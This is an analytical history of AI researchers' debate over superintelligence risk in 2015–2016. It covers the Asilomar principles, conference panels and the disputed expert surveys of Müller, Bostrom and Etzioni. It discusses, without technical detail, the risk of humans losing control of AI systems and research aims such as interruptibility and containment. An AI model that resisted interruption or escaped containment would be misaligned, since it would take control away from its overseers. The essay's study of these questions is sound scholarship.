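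Eighteen of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover research culture, privacy, shared prosperity and weapons, among other topics. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues", use the vocabulary that the 2015 letter had avoided. Under these principles, AI that improves or copies itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures", superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, and catastrophic and existential risks should receive "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

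The principle's last phrase explains how so many people could sign it while disagreeing about the risk. Expected impact is the harm multiplied by its probability, and the principle does not give the probability. With eight billion lives at stake, a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten should plan as if for 800 million deaths, and one who puts it at one in a billion should plan as if for eight.

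Two signatories also interpreted another of the five principles differently. This was "Capability Caution", the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Weld agreed with it as a scientist because he disliked unjustified assumptions of any kind, but he said it "bothers me". He thought it hinted that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he considered that idea a distraction from job losses and from terrorists with AI systems.

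Ninety per cent is also a share of the people one institute invited, not of the profession. The rules again discouraged anyone from reporting who said what, as Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) explained, so there is no way to tell how hard the sceptics argued. Even so, the conference marked a change from 2009, when a panel of leading researchers had suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were. In 2017 leading researchers, including Bengio, signed a text that mentioned "existential risks".

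### Two presidents of AAAI

Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third names on the January 2015 letter. Fifteen days after its release, they published *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) on a computing research blog. The post began with the "several luminaries" who had been speaking about the threat of AI. They described three risks that deserved more work: programming errors, cyberattacks, and systems that carry out an instruction too literally. They also wrote that "AI doomsday scenarios belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact." A forum thread now titled *(misleading title removed)* preserves long extracts from the post.

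The person who started the thread read this as a dismissal, and complained that the two had not considered whether superintelligence would make a system harder to control. Others told him that he had quoted them misleadingly, since the next sentences called for more research and funding, and he dropped his original title. Both readings were partly right, because the post was dismissive about doomsday but serious about safety.

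In October the pair published a fuller version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, which is read across computer science. They observed that the prominent people who feared for humanity's survival were "mostly from outside of computer science", but did not treat that as a refutation. Researchers' arguments over who could speak for the field mostly took place on conference panels. The pair were doubtful about an intelligence explosion, writing that it ran counter to what is known about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They conceded that nobody had done formal work on the question, and that a system which redesigned itself might still make significant jumps. Their claim is more guarded than the one François Chollet made two years later, and easier to defend, but like his it leaves open whether the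 limits are anywhere near human ability.

They then urged their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks:

- **Bugs.** Engineers test autopilots exhaustively, but nobody yet knew how to guarantee the behaviour of a system that had learned from data.
- **Cyberattacks.** An attacker could corrupt the training data as well as the program.
- **The Sorcerer's Apprentice.** Told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, a car might drive at 125 miles an hour. (In January it had been 300.)
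- **Shared autonomy.** A pilot who suddenly takes over from an autopilot may not know what the aircraft is doing.
- **Economic effects.** Automation may be widening the gap between output and ordinary wages.

The third of these is the same problem Russell had described. Dietterich and Horvitz recognized this, writing that many stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on the theme. They answered that a system must work out what people intend and know when to stop and ask for directions. This describes what a solution would achieve but not how to build one, and the critic in the forum had already objected that no such solution existed. But by listing the problem between cyberattacks and autopilots, they presented it to engineers as ordinary professional business, which Musk could not have done.

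The October article omits the line about science fiction. Instead, the two wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating the possible loss of control of machine intelligence "via any pathway", even though they judged the risk very small and far off. They also asked for deeper study of whether superintelligence could cause even a temporary loss of control. They may have changed their minds, but they had signed a call for safety research before they wrote the dismissive line, so the difference may be mostly one of tone between a blog post written during a media panic and a considered article nine months later.

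### Stanford's hundred-year study

Horvitz had meanwhile set up the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford, which is to produce a report on AI and society every five years for a century. In its founding memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz traced the idea to the AAAI panel he had convened in 2008. In their agenda, Russell and colleagues quoted a passage from the memo in which Horvitz raised the concern that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" through the rise of superintelligences that do not act as people wish. He asked whether this was possible, how it might happen, and what research would help.

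A panel led by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin published the study's first report in September 2016. The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. It addressed a narrower question than Horvitz had asked. The report's subject was life in a typical North American city in 2030, and most of it deals with transport, health care, schools, policing and jobs. The panel could therefore reassure the public about the next fifteen years and leave the possibility of a later loss of control for a future panel to consider.

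### Adopted, redirected or contained

These texts responded to the outsiders' concern in different ways. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark adopted it, but expressed it in technical language in the second half of a document that most signatories had no need to study closely. Dietterich and Horvitz focused mainly on nearer-term problems but gave the original concern a little space. The Stanford panel kept it within limits. The weapons letter belonged to a separate cause that had some of the same supporters.

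The leaders' overall position in 2015 looks much like the one that Horvitz and Selman had reported in 2009. The leaders were still sceptical about an intelligence explosion and still wanted more research on keeping complex systems under control. A year of warnings from Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had not changed their views much. But thousands of people were now willing to sign a call for that research, and they had a list of problems to work on.

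The outsiders deserve some of the credit for that. Tallinn helped pay for the Puerto Rico meeting. Dietterich and Horvitz opened both of their articles by mentioning the luminaries, and probably would not have written them in that form, or that year, without the publicity. But Horvitz's hundred-year study grew out of his own panel, and Russell, who did more than anyone to turn the worry into a research programme, was a practitioner who had been warning in public for as long as Hawking had.

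## What researchers said on conference panels

At conferences in 2015, some of the researchers who had signed the January letter argued about AI risk. Stuart Russell had already chaired a panel called "What if we succeed?" in August 2013, nine months before Hawking's article, at IJCAI in Beijing, the field's main international conference. The speakers included a former president of AAAI, the developer of Google's driverless car and a researcher from Bostrom's institute. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who also spoke, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (2013) an argument about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. When one optimist said that catastrophes had only ever wiped out particular groups of people, Bryson answered that groups were getting bigger.

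The hall was full, even though it was a Friday afternoon with no research talks left and several of the speakers had wondered whether anyone would come. A big audience for the same subject in 2015 therefore doesn't prove that Musk or Hawking created the interest.

### Who should answer the outsiders

The best documented panel of 2015 took place at IJCAI in Buenos Aires on 29 July, in the same week as the autonomous weapons letter. More than a thousand AI specialists attended the conference, according to Robohub's *#IJCAI15 brings together leading researchers in AI* (2015). Much of the panel's agenda was about the field's rival societies and conferences, but the questions in IJCAI's *Who speaks for AI?* (2015) also included whether societies should respond to "ill-informed pronouncements about AI" and how researchers should inform the public about AI's potential existential risks.

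Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who became IJCAI's president that year, chaired the discussion. *Who Speaks for AI?* (Eaton, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), published in December, collects the views that Wooldridge, five of his six panellists and five other leading researchers wrote down afterwards.

Wooldridge was the most troubled by the outsiders. For 25 years he had joked over coffee about silly press reports on AI. The new reports were different because they quoted public figures with "impeccable scientific credentials", and journalists had begun to discuss AI in tones they once reserved for nuclear weapons. He did not believe that AI was an imminent existential risk. But he complained that the silence from the professional societies had been "deafening" and that the people who knew what AI could do had contributed nothing to the debate.

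Wooldridge exaggerated the field's silence. Etzioni, Ng, LeCun and Brooks had all spoken out by then, and Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, said in his own statement that the society's officers regularly answered journalists and that he and Horvitz had published an article on these fears. Wooldridge had a better case that the societies themselves had been silent, since Dietterich and Horvitz wrote under their own names. He also described the outsiders as warning of an imminent danger, which Bostrom had expressly denied.

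Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University blamed his colleagues as well as the outsiders. In his panel statement, *Don't think of a Killer Robot* (2015), he complained that the press had swung from calling AI a disappointment to announcing that it would take over. He called researchers "complicit", citing that week's coverage of IJCAI, which was mostly about autonomous weapons. Russell, who had the idea for the weapons letter, sat on the same panel. Kambhampati wanted researchers to emphasise AI's benefits. He was programme chair for the 2016 conference and said the organisers had deliberately chosen "Human-Aware AI" as its theme, although a theme about stopping AI's risks would have suited the media better.

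That is a small but documented case of a professional body reacting to the alarm by steering away from it. A conference theme doesn't stop anyone from submitting a paper on safety, though, and research on how machines and people work together overlaps with much of what Russell wanted.

Russell argued that a scientific society may take positions on policy. The American Medical Association forbids its members to take part in executions, and the American Physical Society has a policy on nuclear testing. He conceded that a society might alienate members who disagree, stray beyond its expertise or intrude on the business of governments. He replied that it could decide democratically and use common sense, and that any organisation may advocate a policy without governing anybody. He also argued that staying neutral did not make a society blameless, because "inaction is a form of action". He added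 that a society can command media attention, whereas individual scientists get little compared with politicians and celebrities.

Barbara Grosz of Harvard wanted societies to supply facts and to be wary of taking political stances. She quoted the philosopher James Moor, who was struck by how often ethical disputes turn out to be disagreements about facts. Her model was a book that two learned societies published before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum to inform voters without swaying them. She also asked how many members must dissent before an opinion is no longer the society's. Russell's democratic procedure doesn't fully answer her question, because a position that passes with 55 per cent of the vote still misrepresents the other 45 per cent.

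Her own proposal works well for questions researchers can investigate, such as whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian. It would have helped much less with superintelligence. That dispute is also largely about facts, but it concerns machines nobody had built, so a society could have reported little except that its members disagreed.

None of the statements named Hawking, Musk, Gates or Bostrom. Only Wooldridge mentioned existential risk, and he said he didn't think it was imminent. Even Russell gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as his examples of urgent concerns. The outsiders' warnings led researchers to discuss who should talk to the press, but hardly anyone discussed whether the warnings were right.

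Some of the leaders were also afraid of what the public might do. At the same conference, Grosz gave a talk on Horvitz's hundred-year study. One question on her slides was whether anxiety about losing control of machines could lead to "a shutdown of important AI research". She also asked one group in the audience to identify a costly or catastrophic outcome of AI systems and ways the field could make it less likely.

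### Deep learning researchers on "AI fear"

Earlier that July, six well-known researchers had discussed the future of deep learning at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Kyunghyun Cho, one of the organisers, summarised the discussion in *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (2015). He wrote it from rough notes on the plane home and warned that almost all of his quotations were paraphrases.

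By one account, Kevin Murphy of Google called fear of AI a huge distraction from problems such as climate change and inequality, and said this oversold speculation needed to stop. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun agreed. Neil Lawrence, then at the University of Sheffield, was more worried about the few companies that held most of the world's data. Bengio and LeCun had both signed the open letter six months earlier, so they supported safety research even though they thought the public alarm was a nuisance.

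Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was the only panellist who had dealt in person with the famous people worried about AI. He said that he had introduced Musk to AI, which may have been what alarmed Musk. He also said that he had reassured Musk in recent months, and that Hawking was less worried after a three-hour conversation. He thought people should prepare for advanced AI rather than fear it. Hassabis ran a laboratory that stood to benefit from calmer headlines, and Musk's speech to the American governors two years later showed that any reassurance had not lasted.

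For the last question, Cho himself asked what the panelists' companies would do if they built a truly working AI agent, perhaps by accident. Murphy, LeCun and Hassabis all replied that it would not happen that way, because thinking machines would come from the gradual work of many people. LeCun concluded that there was no cause for concern, and Hassabis that there was time to prepare and that people should use it. In 2017, Rodney Brooks made much the same argument from gradual change.

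### "Algorithms Among Us"

NIPS, the leading machine learning conference, devoted six hours to the subject on 10 December 2015. Lawrence (2016), in *Machine Learning Futures 1*, explained how researchers there came to discuss it. When Musk talked about summoning a demon, the people behind the latest advances found it ridiculous that their "faltering steps" in recognising speech and objects could be anywhere near a demon. Some weeks later, at the 2014 conference banquet, a few of them discussed how the publicity might affect their research. They disagreed about what mattered most, but all agreed that they had to join the debate because otherwise someone else would speak for them.

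Lawrence named Musk's warning as a reason he and his colleagues began to speak in public, but they still thought Musk was wrong about the demon. Lawrence contributed a series of articles on data and privacy.

Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan proposed the 2015 symposium, and the conference chose it as one of three. Shanahan, an Imperial College roboticist, had appeared on Scott Alexander's list of concerned researchers that May. Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015) announced the symposium somewhat defensively, warning that machine learning researchers must engage with public discourse or become its victims, as had happened in genetic engineering. *NIPS 2015* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists a panel on near-term issues, one on whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and one on research priorities "if we succeed".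 Bostrom gave a talk and sat on the research priorities panel with seven others, including LeCun, Ng and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

The second panel had the sharpest disagreement. LeCun, Ng, Legg, Dietterich and the psychologist Gary Marcus discussed AGI, and Shanahan moderated. The fullest account is Ariel Conn's *The AI Wars* (2015), written for the Future of Life Institute. LeCun said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant, and repeated his argument that machines would lack the drives that make people harm each other. He and Ng thought AGI was too distant to spend time on, and both raised the possibility of another AI winter.

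Viktoriya Krakovna reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) that Ng's main argument was about forecasting. He said that even superforecasters, people with exceptional records in prediction contests, could not see five years ahead, so longer predictions were useless. Shanahan replied that someone who knows nothing about what happens after five years can't rule out AGI in twenty. Shanahan's reply was fair, because Ng could not be wholly ignorant of when AGI would arrive and also sure that it was remote. But the reply did not establish how likely AGI was within twenty years, and Ng could still have said that he preferred to work on things he understood.

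Legg thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". The press made the danger sound imminent when it was not, but a change this large called for technical and legal preparation in advance. He had specific research in mind:

- goal stability, so that a system keeps its intended aims as it changes;
- interruptibility, so that people can stop it;
- containment, which means running it where it can't affect the outside world;
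- turning thought experiments, such as those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, into precise technical problems.

Legg, a founder of the best-known AI laboratory, had thus found research problems in an outsider's book. He had written about the danger in his doctoral thesis years before, so the book had not changed his mind about it.

Marcus argued that people had to prepare for better AI as well as for AGI, because problems of security and risk had already appeared. The discussion on the first panel supported his point. In *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015), Stephanie Hyland recorded one speaker, probably Lawrence, as saying that in ethics we often don't know what objective to give a machine, and that encoding a single system of values may be a fool's errand. Another replied that there are robust methods for optimising an objective that may be slightly wrong. They were discussing Russell's problem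 of the badly specified objective, but under the heading of near-term issues and without mentioning superintelligence. Robust methods are only a partial answer, because they limit the damage from the kinds of error a designer has anticipated but can't protect something the designer left out altogether, like the forest in Russell's example.

The third panel had a similar practical argument over whether people need to be able to understand how an AI system reaches its answers. Panelists could take a side without believing in superintelligence. LeCun thought that the main benefit of this understanding would be greater robustness, and that researchers could get it in other ways without making the systems less effective. Percy Liang of Stanford replied that researchers have to be able to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer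 definition before anyone drew conclusions.

The speakers came closest to agreement on jobs. Ng called unemployment the biggest challenge. When LeCun said that the world had adapted to the steam engine, Ng and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson replied that technology now moved much faster. Bostrom was unexpectedly optimistic, saying that aristocrats, children and retired people had always managed to enjoy life without work.

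### What Ng said about other people's research

The three written accounts differ on how far Ng supported safety research. Conn quotes him saying he was glad that "other parts of society" were studying the ethics of AI, and adds that he did not want to spend his own time on it. Krakovna reports that he endorsed long-term AI safety research, saying it was not his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it. In Hyland's notes, Ng compares working on AGI to colonising Alpha Centauri but doesn't oppose other people working on AGI itself. She also reports that he compared a committee on evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, much as he had in February.

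Krakovna's account is the most favourable to the Future of Life Institute, which she co-founded, and she had helped to organise the symposium. Conn also worked for the institute, but in the remark she quotes directly, Ng welcomes only work on ethics, which could easily mean privacy or discrimination. Ng may have made all of these remarks during the evening. Microsoft Research has put recordings online, starting with Dietterich's overview in *Symposium*, so readers can check the exact wording. According to the written accounts, Ng was happy for others to study the ethics of AI but did not want to do so himself. The evidence that he supported research on superintelligence in particular is Krakovna's paraphrase.

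### Whether opinion changed during 2015

Conn drew a much larger conclusion from the symposium. She wrote that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, "but that all changed quickly". Towards the end of her article, she qualified this by saying that many researchers "still aren't worried", but that most accept it is better to consider safety sooner rather than later.

The institute co-sponsored the event, as Conn had announced the same day in *NIPS Symposium 2015* (2015), and it had spent the year campaigning for safety research. HuffPost's *The AI Wars* and The Herald's *Battlelines drawn in artificial intelligence war* both reprint Conn's text, so they are not independent reports of the same change.

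Hyland and Lawrence are better sources on this point because neither wrote for the institute, and they support the more cautious half of her claim. Hyland saw a large crowd and was delighted that researchers were discussing the social consequences of their work. She also suspected "an element of 'self preservation'", a wish to protect machine learning's reputation, along with some sensationalism about killer robots. Lawrence said that the audience received the symposium warmly and that many people shared his group's view that researchers should engage. Both describe researchers as more willing to talk, without saying that they had become more worried.

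The people whose views are on record from both the start and the end of the year had barely changed their minds. In December LeCun repeated the argument about drives that he had made in print, and Ng had only changed his comparison from Mars to another star system. Conn was probably also wrong about what researchers thought at the start of the year, since dozens of them had signed a call for safety research by 11 January, and in 2009 AAAI's panel had already wanted more research on controlling complex systems. She wrote that the speakers disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, not whether to do it. That understates their disagreement, because someone who would wait a hundred years to start agrees in principle but does no safety work now.

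Panels are a poor measure of a change like this, because organisers invite people who will disagree or who are famous. If 90 per cent of a field dismissed a risk and 10 per cent took it seriously, a panel with two speakers from each camp would look evenly divided, and it would look the same if the proportions were reversed. Researchers who thought the subject was silly could also go elsewhere. "Who speaks for AI?" ran at the same time as technical sessions, according to the timetable from IJCAI (2015), and NIPS held another symposium, on brains and machines, on the same day as "Algorithms Among Us" (CBMM, *NIPS 2015 Symposium on Brains, Minds, and Machines*, 2015).

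Speakers also have to consider their audience. LeCun, Ng, Legg and Hassabis all worked for companies that sold AI or planned to, and none of them could expect a remark about human extinction to stay private. Panelists sometimes say things just to start an argument. After a panel with LeCun and others in April 2015, Lawrence mostly declined to report his colleagues' opinions in *DALI meeting views on machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2015), partly because they might have been playing devil's advocate.

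Written accounts of the panels may not be fully reliable. After reading Cho's summary of the ICML panel, Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote to him to deny saying there was "nothing to worry" about. Schmidhuber said he had only hoped that very clever machines would take little interest in us, and that he did worry somebody might train a childlike AI as a soldier. Cho also wrote that all the panellists agreed in July that there would be no more AI winters, but by December, according to Conn, LeCun was talking about the likelihood of another one. LeCun may have changed his mind, or one of the accounts may be wrong.

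Researchers probably spoke more freely in private. LeCun proposed a meeting on the future of AI for January 2016 in New York, and it took place under the Chatham House Rule, which makes it easier to be candid by forbidding participants to reveal who said what. Outsiders therefore have no record of each participant's views.

Panels are fairly good evidence of what researchers will say in front of colleagues whose respect they need. Legg recommended research on Bostrom's thought experiments to a machine learning audience, at a conference that almost 4,000 people attended. Hassabis told a room of deep learning specialists to prepare for thinking machines. They probably would not have done so if the famous warnings had made the subject taboo. But both were senior enough to take the risk, and a doctoral student looking for a job might have decided not to.

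In his statement for Eaton and colleagues, Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin proposed that a professional society find out what its members thought about the issues in the news, perhaps by surveying them at conferences. He wrote that the society should appoint a spokesperson or committee to answer the press, and should publish minority opinions alongside the majority's. He admitted that nobody could speak for every researcher, but thought imperfect representation would be better than leaving the headlines to "anyone with an opinion about AI".

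## The first expert surveys and the dispute over them

Nick Bostrom had already tried something like what Peter Stone proposed. In 2012 and 2013, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked four groups of experts when machines would match people at most jobs, and whether that would be good for humanity. Bostrom used the answers in *Superintelligence*, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gave the full results. The polling ended before Hawking's article of May 2014, so the survey shows what some researchers thought before the famous warnings, not how anyone reacted to them.

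Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where the founders of AI had met fifty years before, 123 people voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen.

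### Whom Müller and Bostrom asked

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. They coined the term because words like "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" might have put people off or linked the survey to one camp. They later admitted that "most" was unclear, since it could mean most of the occupations on a list or the occupations in which most people work. A machine might manage hundreds of rare jobs before it could do the few that employ millions.

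They worded their invitation less carefully than their definition. They told the most-cited researchers that the results would appear in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who read the invitation knew roughly what one of the authors thought.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
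|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 per cent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. The mean for the 50 per cent date was much later, 2081, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few picked very late ones. Twenty-eight people answered that HLMI would never become 90 per cent likely. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages, and counting them would push the 2075 date later.

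Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. About 18 per cent, or some 30 people, ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Yet only two said that HLMI would never reach even a 10 per cent probability. The others either skipped the question about dates or contradicted themselves.

Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow if HLMI arrived. The median answer was a 10 per cent chance within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. The most-cited researchers were more doubtful, at 5 and 50 per cent. They mostly rejected a sudden intelligence explosion, as the AAAI panel had in 2009, but saw an even chance that machines would far surpass people within thirty years of matching them.

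The last main question was about the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity, again assuming that it would exist. Respondents divided 100 per cent among five outcomes, giving on average 24 per cent to "extremely good", 28 to "on balance good", 17 to "more or less neutral", 13 to "on balance bad" and 18 to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The most-cited researchers gave 60 per cent to the two good outcomes and 21 per cent to the two bad ones.

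The overall figures depend heavily on who was in the sample. The AGI conferences and the philosophy conference supplied 115 of the 170 answers. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI meetings. Among respondents from the Greek association and the most-cited authors alone, the average probability given to catastrophe was about 7 per cent. Most people at the AGI conferences also did technical work, so they count as practitioners, but they were among the few in their field who had chosen a specialty in which general AI is a serious goal.

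### "One in five experts"

Journalists mistook the 18 per cent for a share of experts. Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an 'existential threat'* (2015) opened with the claim that about 18 per cent of AI experts believed this.

The figure is an average probability, as Müller and Bostrom note beside their results. Suppose nine out of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and one puts it at 90. The average is 18 per cent, and all ten see a real risk, though only one thinks catastrophe is likely. The average would also be 18 per cent if two experts answered 90 per cent and the other eight saw no risk and answered zero. Nobody can therefore tell from the average how many experts "believe" in the threat, even with an agreed definition of belief.

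However, an average of 18 per cent means that at most about 36 per cent of respondents can have put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent or higher. A larger share would have raised the average above 18 even if everyone else had answered zero. Among the most-cited researchers, who averaged 8 per cent, at most four of the 29 can have given an answer that high.

Naked Security did try to allow for the experts who hadn't answered. It argued that even if all of them were optimists, one in twenty prominent researchers (18 per cent of the 31 per cent who replied) still expected to bring about "the end of days". The precaution was sensible, but the calculation again treats an average probability as a share of researchers.

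Luke Muehlhauser had got this right five months earlier, in his article for the World Economic Forum. He reported that the most-cited scientists gave catastrophe an average probability of 8 per cent, and did not mention the higher figures from the conferences. He ran an organisation devoted to the danger, so he had reason to prefer the 18 per cent figure. He also warned readers against relying too heavily on such surveys.

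### Etzioni asks the AAAI fellows

Bostrom spoke at an AI conference in Phoenix in 2016. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, the Duke University computer scientist Conitzer (2016) called him the conference's most controversial speaker in recent memory. Afterwards, some researchers complained on social media that the invitation gave Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. Others asked for open-mindedness, though Conitzer saw nobody endorse Bostrom's ideas. On a panel, Oren Etzioni drew supportive laughs by saying the talk had been blissfully free of data, though he quickly added that this was due to the problem itself. Tom Dietterich repeated his doubts about an intelligence explosion and asked what experiment could test for one.

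Conitzer assumed that most researchers shrugged and went back to work. He thought this was because the field's researchers had fought hard for scientific respectability after AI's early promises failed, and now avoided anything that looked like unsupported hype. That would explain why they disliked talk of AI risk, regardless of what they thought of Hawking and Musk.

Etzioni, who had argued in 2014 that people confuse intelligence with autonomy, criticized Bostrom's evidence in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016. He complained that Bostrom's book gave neither the response rates nor the wording of its surveys, and relied on data collected in Greece. The first complaint was mostly wrong, because the book gives the response rates of all four polls in a note and quotes the definition of HLMI, and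 Müller and Bostrom's paper prints the whole questionnaire. The second was weak, since the Greek association supplied only 26 of the 170 answers. Etzioni would have had a better case if he had objected to surveying people at AGI conferences. Scott Alexander made that criticism on Slate Star Codex, where he welcomed a much larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), partly because it did not oversample "experts at weird futurist conferences".

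Etzioni turned to the fellows of AAAI, whom the association honours for sustained contributions to the field. In early March 2016, AAAI sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows answered, or 41 per cent:

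| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that for 92.5 per cent of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Forty-four fellows gave their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig. Etzioni quoted one comment as "Centuries most likely. But not never." Another fellow, who stayed anonymous, called Bostrom "a professional scare monger" and said they were tempted to call him the Donald Trump of AI.

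Etzioni polled a more distinguished group than most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and he got a better response rate than they did from their most-cited authors. He also admitted that surveys have limited scientific value. But the headline doesn't follow from the answers, because the poll asked when superintelligence would arrive and the headline was about whether it would be dangerous. Etzioni himself lists in his last paragraph "the potential risk of superintelligence" among the valid concerns about AI.

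Other people repeated the headline's claim. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* summed up the experts' opinion as "Not much". The magazine that published Etzioni's article later changed the headline to "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", which is how AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* cites it. The new headline is milder, but the fellows had not answered a question about the size of the threat either.

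### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine. They first objected that Bostrom's argument never depended on an early date, then turned to the poll.

Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered saw at least a 15 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is a share of people, unlike the 18 per cent in the newspapers. But only 29 people in that group answered, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. Dafoe and Russell also chose the 15 per cent threshold and combined "on balance bad", which might mean mass unemployment, with existential catastrophe. Their figure therefore shows that many leading researchers saw a serious chance of harm, but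 not how many of them feared extinction.

Next they argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put the date by which human-level AI was 50 per cent likely more than 25 years away. Superintelligence would come later still, so those results should have led readers to expect most fellows to choose "more than 25 years". Bostrom himself thought the median dates in his surveys were too early. This part of the reply is convincing. The 25 per cent who said "never" are a little harder to reconcile with the earlier results, since only about 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought the chance of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. But superintelligence is harder to achieve than HLMI, and Etzioni's form had no option between "more than 25 years" and "never" for someone who merely doubted it would happen.

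Russell was one of the fellows Etzioni had polled, and he had chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reading therefore counted him among the experts who do not think superintelligent AI is a threat, although he had been warning about it in public since at least 2014. The same reasoning would have put Bostrom in that group too. Russell's answer doesn't show how many others Etzioni misread, but it does prove that a lack of concern can't be inferred from a late date, and the headline depended on that inference.

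Dafoe and Russell added that the same data could have carried the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". They meant it as a parody, and it overstates the result about as much as Etzioni did. The figure covers only the experts who responded, and picking a date on a survey form is not the same as saying that superintelligent AI is inevitable.

They had also accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack. On 2 November 2016 he responded that he should not have quoted the fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and that Bostrom had graciously accepted his emailed apology. He thought the three of them now agreed that scientists should avoid personal attacks and judge claims about risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still said his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not explain how a question about dates could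 provide data about danger, which was the main objection, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences.

The exchange is fairly good evidence that Bostrom himself irritated some senior practitioners, since a fellow of the field's main society insulted him on a survey form and Etzioni chose to print the comment. Etzioni printed only three comments, so the exchange is not evidence that many fellows felt that way.

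### The people who did not answer

In both surveys, most of the people invited did not reply, and neither side made much of this. If their opinions differ from those of the people who did reply, the results have non-response bias, and the surveys themselves can't show how large it is. Otherwise, the only harm is a smaller sample.

Etzioni's poll shows how large the error could be. Of the 80 fellows who answered, 20 (25 per cent) said "never", and another 113 did not answer. Based on the data alone, the true share among all 193 fellows could be anywhere from about 10 per cent (20/193), if none of the 113 would have said "never", to about 69 per cent (133/193), if all of them would have.

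The error that non-response introduces into a survey is (1 − *r*)(*p* − *q*), where *r* is the share of invited people who reply, *p* is the share of respondents who hold some opinion, and *q* is the share of non-respondents who hold it. A low response rate makes a large error possible, but there is an error only if *p* and *q* differ. In Etzioni's poll, 1 − *r* is about 0.59. If half of the fellows who did not reply would have said "never", the poll's figure was about 15 points too low and the true share was nearly 40 per cent.

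The same calculation applies to his 92.5 per cent, which represents the 74 fellows who chose "more than 25 years" or "never". Among all 193 fellows, the share could be as low as 38 per cent if everyone who didn't respond expected superintelligence within 25 years. That is implausible, and so is most of the range for the same reason. But narrowing the range requires outside knowledge of the fellows, and the people who quoted the poll didn't say what knowledge they were relying on.

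Even the direction of the bias is unclear. The poll would overstate support for Bostrom if fellows who thought superintelligence was nonsense deleted the email, and understate it if fellows annoyed by the publicity were more likely to reply.

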